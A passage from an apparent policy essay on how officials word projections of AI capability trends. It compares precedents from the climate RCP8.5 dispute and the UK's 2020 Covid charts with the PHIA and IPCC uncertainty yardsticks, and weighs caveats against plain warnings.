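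Gavin's remark does not transfer well to AI. RCP8.5 came with published assumptions about coal, so a reader who ignored the label could still examine them. An AI projection often has no assumption beyond "current trends", which a reader cannot examine without knowing which trend is meant and over which years. Hausfather and Peters also thought RCP8.5 overstated likely emissions, whereas the seven-month trend in task length has so far understated AI progress. An official who concluded from the climate dispute only that trend lines exaggerate would have been wrong about AI.

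The other precedent is from the Covid-19 epidemic. On 31 October 2020 Sir Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, presented charts at the press conference on a new lockdown in England. One included a projection of 4,000 deaths a day. The condition was in the chart's title, which, as quoted by the Science Media Centre, described winter scenarios for daily deaths in England "if no changes in policy or behaviour".

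The figure caused a row despite the condition attached to it. Osborne (2020) reported in *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'* that the Office for Statistics Regulation had criticised the government for not releasing the data and assumptions behind the figure. Vallance expressed regret if the handling of the data had caused concern. Officials also cut the upper figure on another chart from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000 after finding an error, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*. Hansard (2020) records the health minister Lord Bethell telling the Lords that the regulator was "100% right".

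The Office for Statistics Regulation asked all the UK's governments to share data in a way that supported public understanding. Its director general, Humpherson, told a parliamentary committee that he would raise any instance of the government using unpublished information in public. By that standard, the regulator would have complained about the four-month doubling time in the ministers' letter on the day it appeared, because AISI did not publish its estimate until May. It is less clear whether the regulator would treat an AI test result as a statistic within its remit.

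A warning from the same autumn is evidence in favour of projecting. In September the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, drew wide criticism for warning of 200 deaths a day by mid-November, a near date and a number that anyone could check. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020) that deaths in England and Wales averaged 197 a day in the last week of October. Clarke thought that the out-of-date projections in the October press conference had "muddied the waters".

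### The official rules

Several institutions have rules for stating uncertainty, most of which assign probability ranges to a short list of words. In the UK, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets the standard for intelligence analysts. The table compares the probability yardstick in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) with the IPCC's main terms, as Teigen lists them.

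| UK yardstick | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
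| Remote chance | up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The US intelligence standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, also has seven terms, and its "likely" means 55–80%. A 60% chance can therefore be called "likely" in London or Washington but not in an IPCC report. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The UK yardstick has gaps between its ranges, including one at 50%, so it has no term for the 50% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for AI scores on FrontierMath.

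Analysts also have to say how good their evidence is. PHIA has them rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, according to their information, their methods and how quickly the subject is changing. The IPCC also uses confidence levels, and its authors generally give a likelihood only when confidence is high, according to *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*. Under that practice, a projection of AI task length would probably carry a confidence level but no percentage. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, says the likelihood and confidence scales confuse readers because the same factors matter for both.

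PHIA also warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating it clearly. The safety report's main projection has almost the same form: if the trend continues, agents could complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues do not say how likely the trend is to continue.

Following the yardstick, they could have written this in February 2026:

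> We judge it likely (55–75%) that by January 2030 AI agents will succeed 80% of the time on software test tasks that take a skilled person about 60 hours. METR's trend reaches about 60 hours by then if task length keeps doubling every seven months. Our confidence is low because METR has timed few people on its longest tasks and experts disagree about how long the trend will last. A sharp fall in investment would lower our estimate, and AI that speeds up AI research would raise it.

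This version contains all six caveats and follows PHIA's requirement that analysts identify what would change their judgement. The 55–75% is a placeholder, because the safety report gives no probability for task length. Replacing it would have meant agreeing on a probability or surveying experts, which is the hardest part of applying the yardstick and probably the most useful.

Published probabilities are easy to translate into the yardstick's terms. The METR researcher's January 2026 forecast implied an 80% chance that the best 50% time horizon would exceed about 15 hours at the end of the year, which is "highly likely" on the yardstick.

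Officials can get used to putting numbers on their judgements. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that did this from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first, fearing that readers would mistake the figures for scientific calculations, but they got used to it and paid more attention to their judgements.

### Three views on wording a projection

Kendall and Jarvis acted on the view that an urgent warning should be plain. They told business leaders that "the trajectory is clear" and left out the scope, the threshold and the margin of error. They could defend these omissions by pointing out that the precautions they asked for were cheap and worthwhile at any doubling time. Mann's objection in the climate dispute reflects a related worry that opponents of action will seize on a more moderate baseline. Teigen notes that strong language may be necessary to alert people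 to severe hazards, and his migraine example shows that the wrong kind of hedge can make people much less willing to act.

For the Bletchley summit, the Government Office for Science wrote scenarios instead of projecting a trend. AISI likewise warned that its December 2025 measurements "should not be read as a forecast". The argument for publishing only scenarios or measurements is that people will quote any line drawn to 2030 without the condition that current trends continue, and that a testing body's reputation depends on its tests.

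Bengio's team and the UN panel extrapolated, and put the condition in the same sentence as the result. Bengio wanted to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes. The Office for National Statistics has long projected population this way, because planning for schools and pensions requires a figure. Hausfather and Peters also wanted better projections. They called for realistic baselines and did not ask scientists to stop projecting.

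People who hold these views disagree partly about what happens when officials say nothing about the future. The UK's experience suggests that someone else will extrapolate instead. AISI made no projection, and four months later Kendall asked an audience to "extrapolate this trend" and applied the trend to software engineering, which AISI had not measured. A projection by AISI's own staff would at least have been limited to cyber tasks.

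They also disagree about whether a caveat can survive retelling. Of the eight news reports on AISI's letter compared earlier, three kept the directors' hedge in full, two altered it and three dropped it. The hedge was inside the sentence that Burnham read out. No retelling kept the "upper bound" on AISI's eight-month doubling time, which appeared only in the body of the Trends Report. Eight reports are a small sample, and journalists may treat a Prime Minister's words with more care than a technical finding. But the difference is consistent with the trial by Adams and colleagues, and with Wintle and colleagues' result for numbers in brackets. Putting a caveat inside the sentence it qualifies makes it more likely to be kept, but doesn't guarantee it.

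The argument for dropping detail is that caveats reduce attention or trust. But the health studies found no loss of coverage, and Teigen reports experiments in which people trusted weather forecasts and climate projections more when they gave a range instead of a single figure. His migraine example is the best evidence for dropping detail, but it is an argument for choosing the hedge carefully. Unlike "highly uncertain", "likely (55–75%)" qualifies a claim while still suggesting that the event will happen.

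How much this matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to update its software doesn't need a doubling time, so a plain warning is enough. A government deciding how much to spend on AI chips, or where to set a compute threshold, needs to know what was measured and how likely the trend is to last. For those readers, the evidence favours extrapolating with the caveats in the same sentence. But the rewritten projection above takes more than 40 words to reach its confidence rating, which is too long for a minister to read out in a speech. The safest short version for a speech is a past-tense measurement with its dates, which AISI and the Government Office for Science would have offered from the start.
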